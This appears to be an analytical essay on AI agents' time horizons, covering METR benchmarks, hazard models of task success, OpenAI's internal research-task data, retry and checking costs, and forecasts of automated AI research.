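Under a constant hazard, doubling a task's length squares the success rate S, so the odds of failure (failures per success) rise from (1 − S)/S to (1 − S²)/S², a factor of 1 + 1/S. Since S is at most 1, every doubling should at least double the odds of failure, and it should triple them if the agent succeeds half the time at the shorter length. On METR's original suite, each doubling multiplies the odds of failure by only about 1.8 on average.

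### Horizons from other benchmarks

In July 2025, METR estimated horizons in other fields from nine existing benchmarks. Where a benchmark had separate results for individual tasks or for easy and hard groups, METR chose the horizon and slope that made those results most probable. Where it had only an overall score, METR used the average slope from its own suite and found the horizon that would produce that score. When METR tested this second method on its own suite, the horizons were usually within 25% of its original estimates and always within a factor of two.

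The human times were often rough estimates. For a mathematics contest with 15 problems in 180 minutes, METR assumed that the longest problem took five times as long as the shortest. For another set of mathematics problems, Thomas Kwa timed his own attempts.

Horizons for science questions, mathematics contests and competitive programming were roughly 50 to 200 minutes, similar to those for METR's software tasks. They were 40 to 100 times shorter on OSWorld and WebArena, where agents operate ordinary programs and websites. OSWorld's creators attributed 75% of the failures they examined to inaccurate mouse clicks. Such errors alone could produce a very short horizon. If a two-minute task needs 12 clicks, an agent that misses 5.6% of its clicks and never retries will fail half the time, even if it always knows what to do. METR doubted that clicking explained the poor results on WebArena, where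 agents can read a page's underlying structure instead of looking at the screen.

The estimate for OSWorld also depends on the borrowed slope. An agent that completes 20% of ten-minute tasks has a 50% horizon of two minutes with METR's slope, but 4.3 minutes with a constant hazard. This roughly doubles the horizon, which is far too small a change to explain a gap of 40 to 100 times. Agents can also have very short horizons on physical work. In its post on the limits of the method, METR puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

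For Tesla's self-driving software, METR used the average time between failures. Under a constant hazard, the half-life is 0.69 times this average. Driving probably fits the constant-hazard model better than most office work, because the fiftieth mile is much like the first and depends little on earlier decisions. But we can't tell from the average alone whether the hazard is constant.

### Where length is a poor guide

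Task length predicted success especially well on LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems. METR suspects that the longer problems there are also harder in other ways. Success may therefore fall steeply with length partly because the steps get harder, not just because there are more of them.

On GPQA Diamond, a set of advanced science questions, the time humans take to answer a question seemed to predict success well for the older GPT-4 Turbo but poorly for the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro. Errors in the answer key could produce this pattern. They cause correct answers to be marked wrong on short and long questions alike, and they may account for most of the recorded failures of an agent that makes few real mistakes. METR suggested this might explain o3-mini's unusually flat curve but had not tested it.

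Success at answering questions about videos depended only weakly on the length of the video. Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 81.7% of questions about videos under two minutes and 67.4% about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. The longer videos were at least 15 times as long, so a constant risk per minute of video would have reduced its score on them to the level of guessing. METR also tested GPT-4o mini on 3,000 questions from a benchmark that marks the relevant parts of each video. Its success rate fell by 0.9 percentage points for each doubling in the length of the relevant footage, and the 95% interval included zero.

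These results do not contradict Ord's model, because the length of a video does not measure how long a person needs to answer a question about it. A person can skip through an hour of film to find one scene, so the question may need no more steps than one about a short clip.

On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of real freelance programming jobs, the price of a job had no significant relationship with o1's success rate. If price were proportional to hours of work and the hazard were constant, an agent that completed half of the $250 jobs should complete only 6% of the $1,000 ones. Kwa expected price to be a decent stand-in for an engineer's hours and wrote that he still did not know why it failed to predict success.

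Prices may be a poor measure of working time, for example because some clients pay more for urgent work, in which case Ord's model would be unaffected. Alternatively, the expensive jobs may really take longer but be no harder for the agent, which would be a serious problem for a model whose only variable is length. Timing people on the same jobs would show which explanation is right. Until someone does that, METR recommends reporting the share of jobs completed or money earned rather than a "task value horizon".

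### Research tasks inside OpenAI

Data from real work are less artificial than benchmarks, but also less controlled. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) describes how the company measured its agents' success on tasks from its own researchers. An AI classifier judged the outcomes, and OpenAI grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would need. It excluded tasks whose outcome was uncertain.

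OpenAI published newer figures in November in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). The table gives the success rates without human intervention, as reported in The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). The last row squares the success rate for the shorter tasks, which gives the constant-hazard model's prediction for tasks twice as long.

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
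|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| 4 to 8 hours, predicted by a constant hazard | 5% | 21% |

Success rates fall as tasks get longer, but much less than the constant-hazard model predicts. A Weibull curve through the two success rates has a κ of about 0.45 in both months. This is lower than Hamilton's 0.6 to 0.9 for leading agents on METR's tasks, and closer to the 0.37 for METR's human testers.

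Differences between kinds of work probably explain part of this. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports a success rate of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users. Suppose 39% of the shorter tasks in October were of the first kind and 61% were of the second. The average success rate would then be 46%, as OpenAI found. If each kind had its own constant hazard, doubling the length would reduce the two rates to 62% and 6%, and the average to 28%. That is halfway between the 21% predicted by a single hazard and the actual 35%.

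Researchers also choose what to delegate. If they give an agent a full day's work only when it looks straightforward, the longer tasks will be unusually easy for their length. The Rundown AI notes that OpenAI's mix of tasks changed between March and October, so better choices of task may also explain some of the improvement over time.

Counting only unassisted successes understates how useful the agents are. In the six months before the September report, over half of the successful four- to eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention. Including these assisted successes therefore more than doubles the success rate. Some interventions presumably rescued a failing run, while others may have changed instructions on a run that would have succeeded anyway.

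### Naam's comparison with benchmarks

Ramez Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what agents can do in real research. Naam estimated 80% horizons for internal work from OpenAI's data and from Google's model card for Gemini 4 Argon. He compared these with METR-style horizons extrapolated from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. For the same models, the benchmark-based horizon was 33 times as long as the internal one estimated from OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as the one estimated from Google's.

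Naam also estimated a benchmark-based 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models on 1 September. This is 133 times his internal horizon for OpenAI and 177 times his internal horizon for Google, which implies internal horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes. Comparing the same models instead of the best available ones shrinks the gap about fourfold.

OpenAI's success rates are consistent with the 12-minute figure. The Weibull curve for October has an 80% horizon of about ten minutes, although this extrapolates far below the two-hour tasks it was fitted to. Its 50% horizon is about 2 hours 10 minutes, so the 80% horizon is less than a tenth as long. Under a constant hazard, it would be about a third as long.

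Naam's choice of an 80% success rate makes the gap look larger because the internal curve is so flat. If OpenAI's internal 80% horizon is 12 minutes, a ratio of 33 puts the benchmark-based 80% horizon at 6.6 hours. Kwa and colleagues found that 50% horizons were four to six times longer than 80% horizons, so the benchmark-based 50% horizon would be 26 to 40 hours, or 12 to 18 times OpenAI's internal 50% horizon.

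The benchmark side of the comparison is also uncertain. By the same conversion, an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours corresponds to a 50% horizon of more than 100 hours, far above the 16 hours that METR gave in May as its limit for reliable measurements. The 26.7-hour figure therefore depends on a trend continuing well beyond the tasks used to establish it.

OpenAI's estimates and the benchmarks may also measure human time differently. If OpenAI's estimates are for researchers who know their own code, and the benchmark times are for newcomers, the 5- to 18-fold difference in time between METR's contractors and maintainers could explain much of the gap. However, that difference comes from only a few issues, and ErnestScribbler estimated a much smaller systematic error in METR's times, a factor of 2.3.

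A 12-minute horizon also falls in the range where Nguyen and Fithian found that METR's tasks hardly get harder for AI as they get longer. If the same is true of research tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long, a small improvement in reliability could raise OpenAI's 80% horizon from 12 minutes to 30, which would lower the ratio from 33 to 13.

Naam responds to the objections that the Epoch index may be a poor measure, that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google, and that some of the internal tasks may be impossible. The last objection matters most for an 80% horizon. Suppose 15% of tasks at every length are impossible and the agent has a constant hazard on the rest. To succeed on 80% of all tasks, it must complete 94% of the possible ones, which makes its 80% horizon 3.7 times shorter. Its 50% horizon shrinks by only 23%. Impossible tasks cannot be the whole explanation, because with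 46% success on the shorter tasks, this model predicts 25% on the longer ones, well below 35%.

The direction of Naam's conclusion is better supported than the size of the gap. Naam argues that benchmark designers favour clear-cut tasks because a program can score them, and METR agrees that benchmarks are probably easier than real work in the same field. Developers can also train agents directly on anything a program can score. Google DeepMind's safety report on its model, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), finds that AI is automating some parts of AI research but not significantly accelerating the whole process.

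Naam also argues from OpenAI's 80% horizon between June and October that internal horizons are growing much more slowly than forecast. The success rates for March and October point to faster growth. Agents did better on four- to eight-hour tasks in October than on two- to four-hour tasks in March, so the length they could handle at a given success rate more than doubled in seven months. On the Weibull curves, the 50% horizon grew almost fourfold, close to METR's recent pace, but the changing mix of tasks makes this comparison unreliable.

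### Missing skills and accumulated slips

Some real tasks, long or short, are hard for agents because success is difficult to judge. METR's November 2026 update included two such tasks. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs and, Newsroom America reports, found none useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, is harder to apply to such work because success is poorly defined or slow to confirm. Even so, Kinniment and colleagues found that models are improving on hard-to-score tasks.

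The OpenAI researchers interviewed for the company's November report also criticised agents' research judgment. An agent with poor judgment could choose a worthless question and then carry out every step of the investigation correctly, so making fewer mistakes would not help it.

The table compares two hypothetical agents that each complete half of their one-hour tasks. The first makes random errors at a constant rate. The second makes no random errors but lacks a skill needed for half the tasks at every length.

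| Test | Random slips | Missing skill |
|---|---|---|
| Success on five-minute tasks | 94% | 50% |
| Success on one-hour tasks | 50% | 50% |
| Success on four-hour tasks | 6% | 50% |
| Two runs of a one-hour task both succeed | 25% | 50% |
| One-hour task split into four checked parts, with one retry each | 90% | 50% |

The differences are less clear if longer tasks are more likely to require the missing skill. Success then falls with length for both agents, as in the earlier example of fixed obstacles, and only repeated runs or retries distinguish them.

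METR's results on judgment-heavy tasks look more like the effect of a missing skill than of accumulated random slips. If designing a useful test takes a person 16 hours, an agent with a half-life of 12 hours would have a 40% chance of success on each design if random slips were the only problem. Ten designs would then all fail only 0.6% of the time. Scoring a philosophical argument presumably takes much less time, so accumulated slips are unlikely to explain the models' poor performance there.

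OpenAI's figures are harder to interpret because the low success rate on code for running finished models could come from frequent slips or from a few things the agents cannot do. Researchers rarely have an agent redo a finished task, so ordinary work records lack the repeated runs needed to tell these causes apart. A company could get those runs by saving the starting state of a sample of tasks and having agents attempt each one several times.

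## What the evidence implies about returns to capability

How much a developer gains from improving an agent depends on how far extra computing, research and money lower the error rate, how much a lower error rate lengthens the tasks the agent can finish, and how much those longer tasks are worth. Returns can be high at one of these stages and low at another. For example, task length could keep doubling on schedule while each doubling cost ten times as much as the last, or cheap agents could finish long projects that people then spent days checking.

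### What each halving of the hazard takes

If the hazard is constant, it halves each time the 50% horizon doubles. At METR's original doubling time of 207 days, the hazard falls by about 70% a year. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time of 131 days for models released since 2023, which implies that the hazard falls by 86% a year. The older set of tasks gave 165 days, so part of the apparent speed-up comes from the choice of tasks.

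These are returns per year, and returns per unit of input may be quite different because developers increased several inputs at once. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Greenblatt also noted that developers had greatly scaled up reinforcement learning and completed several training runs much bigger than GPT-4's, without any very large jump in ability. If inputs grew faster than before, each unit of input may have improved ability no more than it used to.

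Training compute alone cannot explain the trend. Fogelson and colleagues estimate that halving the error rate through training compute alone takes about 90 times as much compute, so the 14 halvings since GPT-2 would have taken more than 10^27 times as much. Most of the halvings must have come from other sources, such as better training methods, tools and more reasoning on each task. At that rate, ten times the compute would lengthen the 50% horizon by only 43%. Returns to compute alone are low, and fast doubling depends on developers continuing to find other improvements.

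Running the models also takes more computation than it used to. Ord's essay *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025) estimates that over seven years models grew about 4,000-fold in size and the text they generated per task grew about 100,000-fold. The best horizon went through 13 doublings in that time, from two seconds to about five hours. If computation is proportional to model size times the amount of text, computation per task grew about 4.5-fold with each doubling. Tasks that are twice as long would account for a factor of two. The remaining factor of 2.3 is extra computation per hour of human work, which cheaper and more efficient computing may have offset.

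To find out whether it had, Ord looked at the "hourly cost", which he defines as the cost of having an agent do a task at its 50% horizon, divided by the task's length in human hours. If horizons and total costs both triple every year, the hourly cost stays the same and agents remain as competitive with people as before. If costs grow faster than horizons, METR's trend still shows the length of task agents can do, but not whether using them is affordable.

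Ord estimated hourly costs from a METR chart of the horizon each agent reaches at each level of spending. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks but $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, the same rate as a human software engineer. Its cost per task therefore rose from about $10 to $240 as task length grew by a factor of 2.7, so each doubling of length multiplied the cost by nearly ten. OpenAI's o3 cost $350 an hour at its full horizon of 1.5 hours. Agents with longer horizons also tended to cost more per hour, even at the task length where each was cheapest. Ord called this moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising exponentially. He warned that the chart covered few models, and that METR had apparently estimated the prices for o3 and GPT-5 from those of o1, an older model.

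A more serious problem with the method is that the chart's spending figure is the most an agent may spend on any one task, not what it spends on a typical task at its horizon. GPT-5 needs a large budget to finish some tasks of four hours or more, and those successes raise its 50% horizon to about two hours. Dividing the large budget by two hours overstates the cost of two-hour work. In METR's public records, GPT-5's successful runs on tasks of one to two hours had a median cost of about $1.30 at market rates.

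The same records show no rise in hourly cost from one leading model to the next. Successful runs near a model's 50% horizon typically cost about 3% of what a person would. If a run counts as a success only when it cost less than 1/32 of the human price, the trend since 2024 barely slows, and horizons still double about every three months. Including failed runs, which may cost more than successful ones, doesn't produce an upward trend in hourly cost either. This is better evidence than Ord's because it uses the costs of individual runs. It suggests that running an agent on a task twice as long costs about twice as much, but it leaves out what developers spend on training and research to halve the hazard.

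### How much a halving lengthens tasks

Halving the hazard lets an agent finish longer tasks, and how much longer depends on the shape of its success curve. On a Weibull curve with shape parameter κ, halving the hazard multiplies every horizon by 2^(1/κ). The table shows the result for three agents that start with a 50% horizon of two hours.

| Hazard | Horizons multiply by | 50% horizon | 99% horizon |
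|---|---|---|---|
| Falling (κ = 0.6) | 3.2 | 2 hours → 6 hours 21 minutes | 6 seconds → 20 seconds |
| Constant (κ = 1) | 2 | 2 hours → 4 hours | 1 minute 44 seconds → 3 minutes 29 seconds |
| Rising (κ = 2) | 1.4 | 2 hours → 2 hours 50 minutes | 14 minutes → 20 minutes |

The agent with a falling hazard has the largest proportional gain, but its 99% horizon is so short that tripling it makes little difference. The agent with a rising hazard is far more useful for work that has to be right 99% of the time, both before and after the improvement.

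With Hamilton's κ of about 0.6, real agents gain as much as those in the first row only if the hazard falls as each task proceeds. If the hazard is constant within each task and the average curve is flat only because tasks differ, halving the hazard on every task doubles every horizon rather than tripling it.

Halving the hazard therefore multiplies the length of task an agent can finish by 2^(1/k), where k is Zhao's within-task shape. Zhao's comparison of one run with two measures the same quantity, because requiring two successes doubles the risk and halving the hazard cancels that out. For the leading agents in METR's newer data, the estimates of 1/k listed earlier run from 0.45 to 0.67, so halving the hazard would lengthen the tasks they can finish by only 37% to 59%. The median across all agents on tasks with measured human times is 0.78, which implies an increase of 72%. These results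 are the same whether the risk rises as the agent works or long tasks are riskier throughout.

If k is 2, an agent's hazard has to fall to a quarter of its current level for its horizon to double. Past progress in reducing errors would then be greater than the constant-hazard model implies, but future doublings would be harder. Ten times the training compute would lengthen the horizon by about 20%, instead of the 43% expected under constant hazard.

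### The cost of retrying

An agent can be worth using on tasks it usually fails if attempts are cheap and someone can recognise a success. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability S, the first success takes 1/S attempts on average.

Under a constant hazard, a task five times as long as the agent's 50% horizon is five half-lives long, so the chance of success is 1/32 and the agent needs 32 attempts on average. If each attempt costs 3% of what a person would charge, the total is 96% of the person's price. A Weibull curve with κ = 0.6 gives a success rate of 2^(−5^0.6), or 16%. If every task of this length has that chance of success, the agent needs about six attempts on average, at 19% of the person's price.

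The six-attempt figure is too low if tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose the agent has a 60% chance of success on a quarter of tasks this long and a 1.6% chance on the rest. Its average success rate is still 16%, mostly because of the easy tasks, but it needs an average of 1.7 attempts on each easy task and 62.5 on each hard one, or 47 across all tasks. Using the agent would then cost about 40% more than hiring the person, with most of the money spent on the hard tasks.

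The difference can be even larger. When hazards are exponentially distributed, as in the earlier derivation of the log-logistic curve, the average success rate at five times the 50% horizon is 1/6, which again suggests six attempts. But the median task needs 32, and the average over all tasks is infinite because the rare tasks with very high hazards need so many attempts.

A manager can avoid much of this waste by giving up early. In the example with 60% and 1.6% chances, a task the agent has failed five times is almost certainly a hard one. Stopping after three attempts prevents the worst waste, but the agent then finishes only 27% of tasks, compared with 41% if every attempt at every task had an independent 16% chance of success.

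Cheaper computing extends the range of affordable tasks slowly. If each attempt costs 3% of what a human would charge for the task, a constant-hazard agent breaks even on tasks of 5.1 half-lives. Cutting the price per attempt tenfold allows ten times as many attempts but raises the limit only to 8.4 half-lives. Halving the hazard instead doubles the limit, to 10.1 of the original half-lives.

### Checking, splitting and human time

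These calculations assume that checking costs nothing, which is nearly true when a program can run a complete set of tests. If a person has to spend a fifth of the task's length checking each attempt, an attempt costs 23% of the human price instead of 3%. The constant-hazard agent then breaks even on tasks 2.1 half-lives long. Free computing would raise that only to 2.3, because nearly all the cost is the checker's time.

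When a check is imperfect, a larger share of the results it accepts are faulty on long tasks, because the agent succeeds less often. Suppose a check accepts every correct result and 5% of faulty ones. About 5% of accepted results are faulty if the agent succeeds half the time, and 61% are if it succeeds one time in 32. Retrying until a result passes is therefore a poor way to do long tasks unless the check is much more reliable than the agent.

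Without a way to check results, retrying does not help, because nobody knows which attempt to keep. If an undetected failure does nine times as much harm as a success does good, the agent is worth using only if its first attempt succeeds more than 90% of the time. Under a constant hazard, that limits it to tasks of 0.15 half-lives. If the harm is 99 times the good, the limit is 1/69 of a half-life. The value of a longer 50% horizon in such work depends on how much the 90% or 99% horizon lengthens with it.

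Splitting the work can restore high returns. If people divide a task of five half-lives into five equal parts and check each part before the next begins, the agent needs two attempts per part on average, so it does twice the work of one full attempt. Without splitting, it would do 32 times the work on average. Even if a person spends a fifth of each part's length checking every attempt, the total cost is 46% of the human price. Checking 32 attempts at the whole task at the same rate would raise the total to more than seven times the human price.

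This works only if people can judge the parts separately. A poor choice of database may pass every early test and fail only when the last part of a program depends on it. Retries at a checkpoint also fail if the agent lacks a necessary skill, but the checkpoint at least shows which part a person has to do.

In METR's post on the limits of time horizons, Thomas Kwa argues that doubling an agent's time horizon does not double the degree of automation. An agent with twice the horizon may need half as many human interventions, but it will probably fail in more complex ways that take longer to sort out. If a project goes from ten interventions of 15 minutes to five of 30 minutes, the person still spends two and a half hours on it. Estimating how much an agent speeds up research requires records of the time people spend writing instructions, waiting, checking results and doing the rest of the work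 themselves.

How much a longer task is worth also depends on what the agent replaces. A participant in *The scaling sequence discussion thread with Toby Ord* summarised OpenAI's position: costs are rising exponentially, but so is the value of stronger models. If a task is worth what a person would charge for it, doubling its length only doubles its value. An agent whose cost per task grows faster than the task's length will eventually cost more than the person. Value can grow faster than length if agents do things that people could not do, or could not do in time.

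Some work is valuable even at a very low success rate. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that no scale of AI capability has units that always represent the same improvement, so equal gains in a measured score can have very unequal practical effects. It also argues that for goals such as scientific breakthroughs, any success rate is transformative and a higher one is a bonus. A proof that software can check may justify thousands of failed attempts. By contrast, a payroll program that pays the right amount 90% of the time is nearly useless, and most of its value comes with the last few percentage points.

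### Whether horizons can outrun an exponential

Forecasters who extend METR's trend usually assume that each doubling takes as long as the last. Recent forecasts of this kind were too low. Cotra's January forecast for the end of 2026 had an 80th percentile of about 40 hours, and in March Cotra called the software forecasts much too conservative. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) reports the same error in figures published in March 2025 as a continuation of existing trends. Progress sped up, but that doesn't show it will keep speeding up.

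One argument for further acceleration comes from the definition of a time horizon. An agent that could do anything skilled people can do, however long it took them, would have an infinite horizon, because its success rate would never fall below 50%, whatever the task's length. Exponential growth never reaches infinity, so if developers ever build such an agent, horizons must at some point grow faster than exponentially.

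An agent could have an infinite 50% horizon without being perfect. Suppose its risk of failure is 20% in the first hour and halves every hour after that. Its chance of success levels off at about 65%, so it never falls to 50%. Its 80% horizon is still only one hour. Better error repair or learning during a task could produce such a curve, but Zhao found no agent whose hazard clearly declines during a task.

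Even slight acceleration greatly changes the dates. In the table, the 50% horizon starts at 16 hours, the next doubling is assumed to take 3.6 months, and a working year is 2,000 hours.

| Each doubling takes | Time to a horizon of one working year | Time to 100 working years | Time to an infinite horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% less time than the last | 1.6 years | 2.3 years | 3 years |
| The same time | 2.1 years | 4.1 years | Never |
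| 10% more time than the last | 2.8 years | 8.0 years | Never |

Past data help little in choosing between the rows, because a steady trend, two kinds of accelerating trend and a trend that levels off all fit METR's newer results about equally well.

The opposing argument is that a floor under the error rate would cap the horizon, and that such a floor could go undetected for years. Suppose an agent has a constant hazard and a 12-hour horizon, and that unpreventable fatal errors occur once per 1,000 hours of human work on average. They would make up less than 2% of its current hazard, too little to notice in METR's measurements. After six halvings of the avoidable errors, its horizon would be 367 hours, compared with 768 if there were no floor, and it could never exceed 693. Growth would look exponential at first and then slow down, so the trend so far does not rule out a floor.

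### How forecasts use the horizon

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, originally used METR's horizons to predict when an "automated coder" would arrive, meaning an AI that the leading company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using for coding. The prediction depended heavily on how much easier or harder each doubling of the horizon would be than the last. According to METR, changing that parameter alone could move the date from 2028 to 2050.

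In April 2026, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. By August the group wanted to rely less on horizons, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) named two major weaknesses: nobody knows what horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough, and researchers disagree strongly about faster-than-exponential growth. The group added forecasts based on AI companies' revenue and on how much AI speeds up programmers.

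The target in the method based on programmers' speed is a definite number, unlike an infinite horizon. Kokotajlo estimated that AI had doubled programmers' speed, that the gain above normal speed was doubling every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to 20 times normal speed. The gain therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a forecast of May 2028. But the starting speed is hard to measure. Anthropic's staff surveys gave a fourfold speed-up, while a METR study found a speed-up of 4% to 20%, which METR considered too low.

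The revenue, speed and horizon methods gave Kokotajlo similar dates, though all used his own estimates as inputs. After weighing everything, the three forecasters still had different medians. Kokotajlo's was November 2027, Halstead's January 2029 and Lifland's January 2030. Lifland's 10th percentile was June 2027 and his 90th was October 2070.

The group's November update relied mainly on METR's new *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR observed no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration.

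Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was now making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Even in Kokotajlo's version of their model, the chance of so large an effect by November had been less than 4%. All the forecasters now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. A company would then rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. The forecasters also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will surpass top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

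The forecast dates for a superhuman researcher depend on how progress will respond to more automation, and no longer mainly on the shape of the horizon trend. The group's simple extrapolations put the date between July 2027 and mid-2028. Its full model, restricted to simulations that match the 1.7-fold speed-up, gives a median of February 2027, partly because it includes further acceleration from AI's own work.

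Outsiders can check little of the underlying evidence because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. METR says much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. METR's failure to find strong diminishing returns is still the most direct evidence for high returns in AI research, since it concerns the work itself rather than a benchmark. However, a doubled pace is a return per year rather than per unit of work. If AI systems supply much more research labour than people did before, the hazard could halve twice as often even if each halving takes more work than the last.
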